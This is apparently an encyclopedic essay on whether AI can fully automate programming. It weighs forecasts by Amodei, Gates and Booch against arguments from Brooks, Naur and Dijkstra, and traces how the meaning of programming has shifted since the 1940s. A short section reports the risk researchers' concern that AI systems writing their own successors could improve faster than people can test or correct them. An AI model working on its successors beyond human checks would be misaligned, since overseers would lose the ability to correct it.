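# Can AI automate programming? The claim that it is essentially human, and the argument that human cognition is not unique

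## What the claim says and how the argument against it runs

Programming means turning a stated need into instructions that a computer can execute, which includes designing, testing and repairing the code. People have done it since the 1940s, using tools that automated more and more of the detail. Coding agents, AI systems that read, write, run and correct code over many steps with little or no human help, now do long stretches of the work. This has revived an old dispute about whether machines could ever do all of it.

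Some people say AI will never automate programming because programming is "essentially human". Tang (2024), the founder of LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, listed creativity, collaboration and problem-solving in *AI cannot replace software engineers* as qualities that AI "will never match". Critics usually reply that people once said the same about chess, the quiz show Jeopardy! and the board game Go, until machines beat the best players. They also argue that human thinking consists of algorithms, step-by-step procedures that some other machine could run as well as a brain does.

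### Recent forecasts

The best-known forecasts against the claim come from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In March 2025, he expected AI to be writing 90% of all code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve (Fortune, 2025). Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked the 90% forecast after its deadline. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the forecast had probably not come true, even on the charitable reading that Amodei meant only code at Anthropic.

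Amodei went further at Davos in January 2026, saying that models could do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do within six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest (Small, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*). Soon afterwards, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said on a podcast that the job title "software engineer" would start to go away by the end of 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

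Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has appeared on both sides. In 2025 headlines credited Gates with the view that programming would remain a wholly human profession even a century from now. Windows Central's *Bill Gates says AI will replace humans for most things* took the remark from another outlet, El Cabildo, which attributed it to an interview on the French radio station France Inter. That is thin support for so strong a statement. In another interview that summer, which Fortune (2025) reported in August, Gates said more mildly that AI could not yet do the most complex coding and that people in the field disagreed about whether that would take one year or ten. By August 2026 Gates had looked closely at Claude Code. Gates said in an interview that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) that such systems are now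 "in a meaningful sense better than I am" at coding.

Grady Booch, who co-created a standard notation for software diagrams, called Amodei's Davos forecast "profoundly wrong" in an interview for The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering* (2026). Booch said Amodei misunderstands the profession, because software engineers balance technical, economic, legal and ethical forces, and code is only one of their means of doing so. Booch compared coding agents to compilers, the programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions, and pointed out that Amodei has a company to finance. But Booch also said that people who build simple apps or maintain the systems for releasing software should expect to lose jobs.

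The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They divide the work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering the result. They argue that AI compresses execution, but that better models alone will not automate the other two. In *Coding is NOT solved*, the engineer Ewerlöf (2026) argues that the obstacle is understanding, because people cannot hand it over to AI and they need it to own what they ship.

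The newest of these statements, *What Remains of Software Engineering* (Paxton, 2026), published in late November, falls somewhere in between. Paxton expects agents to take over execution completely, to need help with judgement (which problems are worth solving) and to struggle with taste (what counts as good). Paxton's answer to whether AI will ever handle badly defined problems is "Maybe, maybe."

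Some of this disagreement is about what "programming" means. It can be true both that machines will write the code and that the work around it is essentially human.

### Programming and software engineering

Suppose a physiotherapist wants a web page where patients can book appointments. This request leaves open how long an appointment lasts, whether a patient may cancel an hour beforehand, and what should happen when two patients try to book the same slot at the same time. The answers make up a specification, which states what the program must do but not how. Programming starts from this specification. The programmer chooses how to store the bookings, writes code that holds a slot while a patient pays, tests it, and fixes it when a clock change moves every Sunday appointment by an hour.

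To run the page as a service, someone still has to put it on a server, connect it to a payment company, notice when it stops working at night, and answer to any patient whose details leak. Software engineering covers all of this work, from deciding what to build to answering for the result, and programming is one part of it.

The boundary between saying what a program should do and writing it is not sharp, because whoever writes the code also fills gaps in the request. In *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* (2026), an engineer imagines asking a model for a login page. The model will probably produce a basic one that works. A customer who wants a blue button must ask for it and specify the shade, or keep generating pages until a good one turns up. Any detail the customer doesn't specify is left to chance or the model's defaults. Those defaults may be good enough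 for a login page, but they may not be for the physiotherapist's cancellation rule.

People misread short requests too. In *Software Engineering is dead (again)*, a blogger recalls asking a colleague to put a case study on the web, then finding the original email there as a downloadable file. The blogger takes this to show that software engineers will always have ambiguity to sort out. But the colleague who misread the request was human, so the story shows that unclear requests are hard for whoever receives them, not that only a person could learn to ask the right question.

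Tasks and jobs differ in a similar way. Automating a task means having a machine do all of it to the required standard, and automating a job means automating all its tasks. The engineers Amodei mentioned at Davos let the model write the code and then edit it themselves, so by this definition they have not automated programming, however little of the work they still do.

Wladawsky-Berger (2026) cites a 2019 study of about 6,000 developers at Microsoft, who spent only about 15% of a typical day writing or reading code. Debugging took another 14% and running tests 8%, so programming took 37% of the day in total, still well under half. People often quote the 15% figure alone to show how little of the job AI touches, which is a little misleading. Wladawsky-Berger also reports a working paper which found that when developers took up coding agents, lines of code rose by 741%, proposed changes to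 shared code by 65%, and software releases by 20%. The first figure probably overstates the gain, since agents tend to write sprawling, repetitive code, as Paxton complains. Even so, most of the gain in individual tasks did not carry through to the finished product.

The hours programmers spend on code are a poor measure of how few people can write it, so they don't show that code was the easy part. Rašić (2026), in *"Code was never the hard part" is an insult to all programmers*, asks why companies paid programmers so well and put them through such gruelling interviews if coding is easy, and why so much software has faults.

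### Four senses of "never"

Taken literally, Tang's "never" means that automating the work is *impossible in principle*. No machine of any design could do it, however much time and memory it had. Anyone defending this claim needs a reason that covers even machines nobody has thought of yet.

A weaker claim is that the work is *out of reach of present methods*. On the podcast Oxide and Friends, Booch called large language models, the text-predicting systems inside today's coding agents, "architecturally incapable of abductive reasoning". Abduction is reasoning from an observation to its best explanation, as programmers do when they look for the cause of a bug. If Booch is right, language models can't reason this way, but a machine with a different architecture might. An older essay by mort‑ora‑y, *Programming won't be automated, or it already has been*, also fits this weaker claim, despite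 its title. In it, mort‑ora‑y argues that turning vague requirements into a usable product would take human-level AI, and then tells a commenter that such AI is coming.

*Not soon* is a claim about dates, and it was roughly Gates's position in the summer of 2025. People can easily turn it into the stronger claim "never", because each missed forecast looks like evidence that what was predicted cannot happen. Gates warned against that inference in a January 2026 letter, according to GeekWire.

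Finally, the work may be *possible but not wanted or allowed*. Gates now proposes a category of "Human Reserved" work that people would "set aside" for themselves as AI and robots improve (essay quoted in The National, 2026). *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (Axios, 2026) compares this work to nature reserves, land that a society could develop but chooses not to. Gates's examples there are childcare and jury service, and the most he could imagine protecting at first is 40% of jobs. A law requiring a named engineer to approve the software in a pacemaker would apply the same idea to programming.

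One person's "never" can combine several of these. In Wladawsky-Berger's summary, Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why they think delivery will stay with people. Today's AI is too unreliable for a company to ship important software without examining it, and human teams remain accountable for what they ship. Better systems could remove the first obstacle, but the second depends on whom people choose to hold responsible and could remain however much the machines improve. The "won't" in their title therefore depends mostly on accountability.

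### The two arguments

The first half of the reply is inductive. It generalises from past cases:

1. People called several earlier tasks essentially human, and machines later mastered them.
2. Programming is like those tasks in the respects that matter.
3. So machines will probably master programming too.

The evidence for the first premise may be selective. A list of tasks that machines mastered contains no failures, and a fair count would include the tasks that people called human and that machines still cannot do. The argument depends more on the second premise. A board game has fixed rules and a definite winner, so a system can practise against itself and learn from the result. Some programming is similar, since code either passes a given test or fails it, but there is no such test for whether a program fulfils the physiotherapist's wish. Paxton likewise argues that reinforcement learning,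 which trains a system by rewarding success, needs a clear objective, and that most real problems lack one.

The second half of the reply is deductive, so that anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion:

1. Human thinking is algorithmic.
2. Any algorithm that a brain runs, another machine can run, or can match in its results.
3. Programming is human thinking.
4. So a machine can program.

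This argument appears in brief in *Isn’t there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, a page in the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the page, intelligence consists of algorithms and individual computations that brains perform, although no one yet understands how. The page also argues that even if some part of biological reasoning were very hard to build into a machine, AI could do the same work differently, as the chess computer Deep Blue found winning moves in a very different way from Garry Kasparov.

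Someone who gives up the first premise can still fall back on the claim that machines will match the results of human thought by other means. But nothing then guarantees that they will, so the support has to come from cases like Deep Blue, and the argument is inductive again.

The third premise also needs care, because the conclusion follows only if programming is nothing but thinking. That seems close to true for writing and repairing the booking page, but it is false for software engineering, which includes being the person a patient can sue. That is a legal position, and carrying out an algorithm is not enough to hold it.

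If the deductive argument is sound, it refutes the claim only in the sense of "impossible in principle". The machine it shows to be possible might still need a design that nobody has found, be three centuries away, or be illegal to use, so the claim could still be true in the other three senses.

The inductive argument, if it is good, also shows that "impossible in principle" is probably false, since anything that will happen is possible. To count against "not soon", it needs a further premise about how quickly machines master such tasks. It has little force against "out of reach of present methods", because past successes came from several different methods. Refuting that sense of the claim requires building a system with present methods that does the work. Neither argument counts against "not wanted or allowed", because people can reserve an activity for humans even when machines can do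 it, as they still do with chess tournaments.

### Why AI risk researchers follow the question

AI systems are software, and researchers build, train and test them largely by writing code. A system that can program can therefore do part of the work of making its successor, and a successor that programs better can do more of it. In the essay quoted in Outlook Business' *Software Engineering Might be Obsolete Soon, ‘Agentic Engineering’ is the Future*, Amodei reports that AI-written code already substantially speeds up Anthropic's work on its next systems, and that one generation might build the next autonomously within one to two years. The fear is that AI systems would then improve faster than people could test or correct them. Progress also depends on computing hardware and on someone deciding which experiments to run. But a rule that kept people in charge of hospital software would not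 slow a laboratory that let its own AI systems work on their successors.

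## What in programming is said to need a human mind

Tang lists creativity, collaboration and problem-solving without explaining why a machine could not have them. Better arguments come from people who knew large programs well and tried to explain what made programming hard. Edsger Dijkstra, Peter Naur and Fred Brooks wrote the best known of these arguments between the late 1970s and 1986, when machines could generate only a few narrow kinds of program. People who defend the claim that programming needs a human mind still draw on all three.

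### Essential difficulty

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of programming into accidental ones, which come only from the tools, such as an awkward programming language or a slow computer, and essential ones, which are "inherent in the nature of the software". Brooks thought the hard part was specifying, designing and testing the interlocking concepts that make up a program, and that writing them in a programming language was much easier.

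Brooks gave four reasons for this. Large programs are unusually complex because programmers merge parts that are alike, so the remaining parts all differ. A program must also conform to systems other people designed, such as the message format of the physiotherapist's payment company, which follows no general principle a programmer could work out. It has to change whenever its users, the law or the computers it runs on change. And it has no shape in space, so no drawing can show all of it the way a floor plan shows a building.

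This led Brooks to a limit on how much tools can help. If accidental work takes up a fraction *a* of all effort, a tool that removes it leaves 1 − *a*, so the work goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Removing half the effort doubles the speed, and a tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths. Brooks believed that programmers already spent most of their time on the essential part, and predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within ten years. The Microsoft developers spent 37% of their day on code, debugging and tests. If a machine did all of that and nothing else changed, then by the same formula they would work 1/0.63, or about 1.6, times as fast.

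Brooks defines essential difficulty by where it comes from, which leaves open who can overcome it. But people often read "essential" as "human". The blog post *Software Engineering is dead (again)* calls AI the biggest attack ever on accidental complexity, but says that essential complexity "still requires human judgement". Yet the payment company's format is as arbitrary for a coding agent as for a person, and either can learn it by reading the documentation and sending test payments. The sum also assumes that the essential work takes as long as before. If an agent designs and tests the program as well, 1 − *a* shrinks too, and the limit no longer holds.

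Brooks did doubt that AI would get that far, but his reasons concerned the AI of the 1980s. Expert systems, which apply rules that human experts have spelled out, need experts who can explain what they do. "Automatic programming", generating a program from a statement of the problem, worked only in areas such as sorting, where a few numbers describe the problem and people already know the methods. Brooks found it "hard even to imagine" how this could extend to ordinary software. Language models can now do this for ordinary software, though not reliably. This removes a reason for repeating Brooks's forecast now, though it doesn't refute the original, which covered ten years.

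Brooks comes closest to saying that software needs people when he discusses great designers. He calls software construction a creative process and compares the gap between great and average designers to the one between Mozart and Salieri. But he was comparing people with each other, to advise companies on whom to train and reward. Concluding that no machine could design well requires the further assumption that only people can be creative, and Brooks offers no argument for that.

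### The theory in the programmers' heads

Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is a "theory" that the programmers build up, and that the program text is secondary. Ewerlöf similarly calls code a side product of reaching clarity. Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that people have a theory of something if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program know which part of the world each piece of code deals with, why the code is as it is, and how best to fit in a change. Naur held that nobody could write this knowledge down in full, and called it "inextricably bound to human beings".

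Naur's main evidence was a story about two teams. Team A had written a compiler that team B wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. Team B received the annotated code, extensive written design discussion and personal advice from team A, but several times proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, while ignoring facilities that the documentation discussed at length. Members of team A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over team B's compiler without team A's help. After about ten years, their additions had made the original structure useless, though it was still visible.

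Naur pointed out that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all behave correctly, and that some of those ways fit the design while others ruin it. Anyone who judges programs only by tests could therefore miss that an agent's patches are ruining the design, as team B's did.

Naur explained the failure by arguing that, to change a program well, a programmer must see how the new demand resembles what the program already does. He thought no list of criteria could capture such a resemblance, just as none captures the likeness between two faces or two tunes. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that only people can see the resemblance. Phones recognise their owners' faces using networks that engineers trained on examples, without writing down criteria for facial likeness. If the numbers inside a trained network count as criteria, then criteria can capture a likeness, and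 Naur's premise is false.

Researchers have begun to test whether a machine can hold anything like a theory of a program. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded the internal activity of two language models working as coding agents on 1,231 programming tasks. A simple statistical classifier could often detect from that activity alone whether the current version of the program passed its tests. Given one passing and one failing case, the best classifier ranked them correctly 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other classifiers predicted the outcome of edits better than chance up to about 25 steps before the agent made them. So the models carry some information about the program's state and likely future, though part of it may come from test results the agent has just read. Naur also meant much more by a theory than knowing whether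 the tests pass.

*Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) came closer to Naur's question by having six models map the structure of small, artificially generated codebases. Each model had 20 actions, such as opening a file, and after every three it had to write down which modules depended on which and what design rules held. The best model scored 0.68 for its map of the dependencies, where 1 is complete and correct, while the best simple program that explored by fixed rules scored 0.58. The models also found design rules, such as a ban on one module using another directly, which the simple programs never did. But one large model lost track of modules it had already found, while a smaller model from the same family kept its map intact. Sapunov calls these results preliminary, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

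A machine might also keep its theory in writing. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) accepts that, if Naur is right, a model cannot learn the theory and the programmer has to hold it, but it also presents the view that well-composed natural language conveys a program's theory very effectively. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, argues that an agent's theory has to be stored outside the agent, mainly in code, which anyone can run to check whether the theory still holds. Naur's story counts against both proposals, since team B had good documents and still missed the design. But team B's members were people, and the story doesn't show what an agent that rereads all the documentation before every change would miss.

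Naur called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a theory from documents alone, but then described doing so as costly and likely to produce a theory that differs from the original. The milder claim is more plausible, and a different theory may be good enough if it fits the program.

In *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work*, Alenezi (2026) draws on Brooks and Naur to argue that the hardest problems in software engineering are understanding, coordination and judgement. The argument leaves open whether machines can learn to do these things.

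### Programming in plain language

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra objected to instructing computers in English or Dutch instead of a programming language. He argued that formal symbols are a privilege rather than a burden, because a few simple rules for handling them exclude nonsense that is nearly impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He thought Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, while symbols let schoolchildren do what once took a genius. He argued that switching to English would make the machine far more complicated and might not make its user's life easier. He suspected that such machines would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use".

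Machines that can be programmed in natural language took decades to make, and people now argue about how hard they are to use. But Dijkstra objects to natural language as a notation, and his objection applies just as much to a brief written for a human programmer. It is a reason to put a precise notation between the request and the running program, which a coding agent does whenever it writes Python.

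In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the blog Haskell for all, Gabriella Gonzalez turns Dijkstra's point against coding agents. Gonzalez argues that a specification precise enough to produce a working program reliably must become code or something very like it, so writing the specification saves no work. Gonzalez's example is Symphony, a program for managing coding agents that OpenAI says an agent can build from a written specification. The specification includes lists of database fields, passages that are nearly code, and a formula for the delay before retrying a failed task, which starts at 10 seconds and doubles each time up to five minutes. Gonzalez gave the specification to Claude Code and asked it to write the program in Haskell. The result had several bugs, and even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on a sample request to create an empty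 repository.

The trial shows that a long specification can still fail to produce a working program, but it doesn't show that a specification has to be code. By Gonzalez's measure, Symphony's specification was a sixth the size of OpenAI's program. Gonzalez also mentions YAML, a data format with an extremely detailed specification and an official set of tests. Most YAML software still doesn't fully follow them, and human programmers wrote most of that software.

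A specification can also be much simpler than any good program that meets it. Panchekha, who works on formal specifications of web-page layouts, uses the Fibonacci numbers as an example. Their specification is that the first two are 0 and 1 and each later number is the sum of the two before it. A program that follows this literally recalculates the same numbers many times, and it applies the rule or looks up a starting number about 41 billion times to reach number 50 in the series. A program that stores the last two numbers needs only 49 additions. Finding the second program is programming, and the specification doesn't contain it.

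In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) gave Claude Code a 926-word description of a coding agent, and Claude Code turned it into a working program without manual edits. Given the same description, that program then wrote a second coding agent that also met it. Monperrus checked both by hand, and warns that the specification is simple and that weaker models fail at the task. A language model had also written the description, so the human contributed little more than the idea.

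### Where the missing information comes from

Information theory helps explain how so few words can be enough, and it makes the argument against AI more exact. Suppose that 2ᵏ programs fit a request equally well and the client wants only one of them. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so finding the right program takes *k* answers, or *k* bits of information. If the physiotherapist's request leaves ten yes-or-no questions open, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible booking pages, and picking the right one takes ten bits. However good the model is, any bits missing from the request have to come from somewhere else.

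Many of the answers come from convention. Suppose that nine clients in ten would give the usual answer to each of ten yes-or-no questions, and that the answers are independent. By Shannon's formula (−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), with *p* = 0.9), each answer carries only about 0.47 bits on average. A model that has learned the usual answers from existing programs starts with more than half of the information. But if it always assumes the usual answer, it gets all ten right in only about 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰). Monperrus's 926 words probably sufficed because almost any conventional choice would have met them.

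The rest can come from users, records or trials. *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* makes the case against AI in these terms, but concedes that tests or existing code can supply what the prompt leaves out. It gives the example of Cloudflare, an internet company that used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular toolkit for websites, and reused tests from the original project to define what the new version had to do. For the booking page, an agent could ask the physiotherapist the ten questions, or study last year's appointment book to see how late patients cancel. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes a system that learns from records in this way. A language model receives a history of someone's actions and writes short Python programs that would explain them.

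An agent can run code to learn facts that nobody has written down. In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus describes an agent that had to work with the messaging service Telegram. The agent ran a short program to create a channel and read the reply to learn its format. It then wrote code to handle such replies. Monperrus calls such short programs probes. In 29,260 records of agents at work, about a quarter of the lines of code belonged to probes.

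A human programmer also starts without the ten answers and gets them from the same places. So the information argument shows that facts about what the client wants must come from outside the program, but not that a programmer must supply them. Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, argue that the better AI becomes at generating software, the more it depends on specifications that people produce. They cite an experiment on regulatory compliance in which GPT-4's accuracy rose from about 41% to 81% when it was given whole paragraphs instead of single sentences. But those paragraphs already existed, and a machine can look up existing text without anyone writing a new specification.

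Some of the information does not exist until the client makes a decision. Brooks wrote that clients usually don't know what they want, and thought they could not fully specify a modern program before trying some versions of it. He therefore recommended quick prototypes, which coding agents can now build with little effort. The physiotherapist could try three booking pages in an afternoon and choose one. A machine might predict that choice, but the page is meant to suit the physiotherapist, who makes the final decision. A human is therefore needed as the client, which is a different role from the programmer's.

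### Simplicity, elegance and human readers

Wenqi He argues in *On “Software Engineering May No Longer Be a Lifetime Career”* that software is only really soft if someone understands it well enough to change it without breaking it. Whether people can understand a piece of code depends on their minds as well as on the code. He infers that only human minds can judge whether code is understandable, and that simplicity and elegance "have no meaning outside of the minds" that experience them. If so, machines could never take over this judgement, however advanced they became.

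The weak step in the argument is the inference that if a standard depends on human minds, only human minds can judge by it. Two paints match if people see them as the same colour, so the standard for a match depends entirely on human vision. But an instrument with no experience of colour can apply that standard. Paint shops use one that measures reflected light and compares the results using a model of average human colour vision, which researchers derived from experiments with volunteers.

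Something similar could work for code. Researchers could time how long newcomers take to make a correct change to various programs, and train a model to predict the results. They would need people as test subjects, but not as programmers. Elegance is harder to pin down than colour, because programmers disagree about it, and Wenqi He is right that automatic measures of code quality miss much of it. Machines may well be poor judges of elegance for now. But that would be a technical shortcoming, and Wenqi He's argument was supposed to hold without one. (A note at the end of the essay credits Claude with part of its wording, so a machine has already helped to put this argument to human readers.)

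It is also unclear how long code will be judged by human standards. If agents do all the maintenance, code that they can safely change meets the practical need, even if people find it ugly. People may still insist on understanding software they have to answer for, but the reason would be accountability rather than maintenance.

### Checking that code is right

*Software Engineering is dead (again)* also argues for keeping engineers because knowing whether code is right is harder than writing it. The blogger's favourite example is a bug that Bloch (2006) described in *Extra, Extra*. The bug was in binary search, one of the first methods that programming students learn. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating.

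The version Bloch wrote for Java's standard library calculated the middle position as (low + high) / 2, where low and high are the ends of the range still to be searched. The formula is mathematically correct, but Java stores these numbers in 32 bits, and the largest number that fits is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If low + high is larger than that, the sum wraps around and becomes negative.

In a list of 1.6 billion entries, numbered from 0 to 1,599,999,999, the first middle position is 799,999,999. If the entry being searched for lies above it, low becomes 800,000,000 and high stays the same, so their sum is 2,399,999,999. That is too large to store, so the computer stores a number 2³² lower, −1,894,967,297. Half of that, rounded toward zero, is −947,483,648. No entry has a negative position, so the program stops with an error. Writing low + (high − low) / 2 instead gives the right position,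 1,199,999,999, because no step produces a number larger than high.

The bug was in Java for about nine years before it broke someone's program. It had been in the textbook *Programming Pearls* for two decades, although the book's author, Jon Bentley, had proved the program correct and then tested it. The bug appears only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s. Bentley's proof was for integers with no upper limit, but the integers in the program had one. In 2008 Bloch credited an engineer at Nokia with noticing that the official C standard did not guarantee that the suggested fix for C would work.

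The blogger concludes that engineers will have to "help close the verification gap". But very good engineers left this gap open. Checking is hard for whoever does it, and a machine could have helped here, because a proof tool that modelled 32-bit arithmetic would have rejected the faulty line. Bloch concluded that programmers need all the help they can get, since careful design, testing, proofs and reviews each miss things.

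None of this is a reason to trust machine-written code. According to Bloch, very few correct versions of binary search have appeared in print, so a model that learns from published versions learns mostly from faulty ones. Sirqueira and Faciroli add that when an AI system derives code, tests and documentation from the same ambiguous requirement, one misreading can end up in all of them. The tests can then pass even though the program is wrong. Bentley had a similar problem when he wrote, proved and tested a program under the same assumption about numbers. A check that did not share the assumption would have helped, and a second person, a different model or a proof tool could each provide one. Such checks find more bugs but cannot show that none are left. But automating a task only means doing it to the required standard, and people have never required software to be free of bugs.

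## How the meaning of programming has shifted since the 1940s

Machines had already taken over much of the first programmers' work by the time Dijkstra, Naur and Brooks asked what made programming hard. In the 1940s a programmer chose every instruction the computer carried out and decided where in its memory each number would go. Hardly anyone does that now, and few people would say a programmer needs to be able to.

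### Turing's masters and servants

On 20 February 1947, Alan Turing lectured on the Automatic Computing Engine, an electronic computer he had designed that would store its own program. No one would run a computer of that kind for another sixteen months. In the lecture, which appears in *The Essential Turing* (2004), he called programs "instruction tables" and divided the people around the machine into masters, who would plan the tables, and servants, who would feed in punched cards, collect data and repair what broke.

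Turing expected the machine to take over both roles. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. The masters would be at risk "as soon as any technique becomes at all stereotyped", because someone could then write an instruction table that let the computer apply it. He saw "a very real danger" that the masters would refuse to let this happen, surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses, "couched in well chosen gibberish", whenever anyone suggested automating it.

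People with a motive to give bad reasons for calling programming essentially human can still give good ones. Brooks and Naur gave reasons that others can check, so Turing's remark is not enough to dismiss them. Turing also did not expect the masters to be replaced soon. He expected the engine to do the work of about 10,000 "computers", then the word for people who calculated by hand, and to need many able mathematicians to prepare problems for it.

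The lecture also explains how a technique becomes stereotyped. Many calculations need interpolation, which estimates a value between two known ones. Turing proposed that someone should work out the instructions for it once and "forget then how it is done". After that, anyone who needed interpolation would take the ready-made cards off the shelf. Fetching the cards is clerical, so whether work counts as clerical depends partly on whether somebody has already worked out the method.

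### From a formula to machine instructions

Two kinds of program, assemblers and compilers, took over most of the work of writing machine instructions. The line x = a + b shows what each of them does. On the IBM 704, a large scientific computer of the 1950s, the line becomes three instructions. Suppose that a is in memory location 100, b in 101 and x in 102, with all numbers in base 8:

| Assembly language | Machine instruction | Effect |
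|---|---|---|
| CLA A | 050000000100 | Clear the accumulator, where the machine does arithmetic, and copy a into it |
| FAD B | 030000000101 | Add b to it |
| STO X | 060100000102 | Store the result in x |

The first four digits of each machine instruction give the operation and the last five give the location. Without an assembler, the programmer had to know that 0300 means "add" and keep a list of what was stored where. With an assembler, the programmer writes the left-hand column, and the assembler looks up the codes and fills in the locations. But the programmer still has to choose all three instructions.

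A compiler starts from the formula and also chooses the instructions. This is easy for x = a + b. For x = a + b × c, the compiler must also work out that the multiplication comes first, although it appears last in the formula. The compiler for Fortran, a language that IBM released in 1957, gave each operation a level number as it scanned the formula, and used the levels to order the instructions. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes the compiler's final stage as a fairly ordinary assembler.

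Grace Hopper's group at Remington Rand had built programs called compilers a few years earlier, but these worked more like Turing's shelf of cards, collecting ready-made pieces of program from a library and joining them together. John Backus, who led the Fortran project, wrote in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981) that in early 1954 Hopper's A-2 compiler was largely a tool for fitting such pieces together, and that its users had to write clumsy sequences of instructions rather than formulas. Hopper went on to develop a language made of English words, which influenced COBOL, the business language that a committee designed in 1959 and 1960.

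### What working coders thought no machine could do

Before Fortran, most programmers doubted that a machine could do their work well. They regarded programming, in Backus's words, as a "creative art that required human inventiveness", because a good programmer found ways to make a slow and awkward machine run fast. They also had evidence for their doubts, since the early systems for "automatic programming" made the computer five to ten times slower, and some promoters claimed that these systems had almost human understanding when they really just did clerical tasks clumsily.

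Backus's team feared that nobody would use Fortran if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones, so the compiler had to do some of the work that programmers thought required inventiveness. For example, B/2 appears twice in a formula for the root of a quadratic equation. The compiler produced instructions that calculated it once and squared it with a single multiplication instead of a slower general routine for powers. The IBM 704 also had only three index registers, which keep track of the current position in a list of numbers. The compiler first generated the program as if there were plenty of them, then analysed how the program would run and adapted it to use only three.

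Backus and his colleagues had expected Fortran to cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth. Their 1957 paper, written after two and a half years and 18 person-years of effort, describes one job. After a one-day course, a programmer wrote 47 Fortran statements in four hours, and the compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging, and would not have made the program noticeably faster. Assuming eight-hour days, writing it in Fortran took a sixth of the estimated hand-coding time. The team warned that a single case chosen by a system's own designers is seldom a good measure of the system.

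In a 1954 report, the Fortran team promised that the language would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". By "coding" they meant writing out machine instructions, a separate step that came after analysing the problem and planning the program. Fortran did nearly eliminate that step for the jobs it suited, but people then began to call writing Fortran "coding", and programmers still had to find faulty Fortran statements, rewrite them and compile the program again.

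Job titles also changed, though not always because the work had changed. In *Transcript of Question and Answer Session*, someone asks Backus when "programmer" replaced "coder". He gives no date but says the change happened for the same reason that janitors are now called "custodians".

### What people meant by "automatic programming"

In 1954, many programmers used "automatic programming" to mean little more than abbreviating operations and naming memory locations, as an assembler does. By 1958, when Backus titled a paper on Fortran *Automatic Programming*, a system had to translate formulas to count as automatic programming. Today programmers use assemblers and compilers without thinking of either as automating their job.

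In 1985, the software engineer David Parnas discussed the history of the phrase "automatic programming" while arguing that nobody could build trustworthy software for the missile defence system the United States was planning. The oldest paper on the subject he knew of came from the 1940s, when programmers punched holes in paper tape by hand. It concluded that automatic programming was feasible, but the system it described was an assembler. Parnas concluded that the phrase had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time.

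Parnas also expected this to continue, because he thought that writing a specification that describes an algorithm is already programming, and that a program a machine produces from any other specification will usually be hopelessly inefficient. The second point no longer holds for much ordinary software. The physiotherapist's request for a booking page contains no algorithm, yet a coding agent can turn it into a page that runs fast enough. Someone could still defend the remark by calling English a higher-level programming language, but by that definition the physiotherapist is also programming when she briefs a human programmer.

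### Simon's forecasts

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI and later a Nobel laureate in economics, expected machines to take over the whole job of programming. In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, he dismissed the idea that programmers would become a powerful elite. He wrote that it was far "more likely that the programing occupation will become extinct", because computers would increasingly program themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and IT Professionals* (Mithas, Kude and Whitaker, 2018) treats this as a forecast of extinction by 1985. Read strictly, the sentence only compares the likelihood of two outcomes, neither of which has happened.

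The essay's forecast of what machines would be able to do is much harder to defend. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) reports that Simon expected machines that could replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. In 1965 he predicted that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Both deadlines had passed by the end of 1985, when expert systems still needed people to write out their rules.

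Mithas and colleagues argue that programmers survived because personal computers and the web later created enormous demand for software, and the work branched into new occupations. This explains why more people programmed, but not why computers did not program themselves. Langlois comes closer to the cause, though he writes about thinking in general. People rely on many unspoken expectations to ignore what is possible but irrelevant, and the computers of the time had nothing similar. A request for a booking page depends on such expectations, since no client thinks to mention that appointments should not be in the past.

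Simon also distinguished what machines could do from what people would use them for. Suppose, he wrote, that computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Then the share of bookkeepers in the workforce should fall and the share of stenographers should rise, even though computers are better at both jobs. By the same reasoning, a machine that can program won't make programmers extinct unless its lead over people is larger in programming than in other work. The 1960 forecast therefore depended on machines' relative advantage in programming as well as their ability to program.

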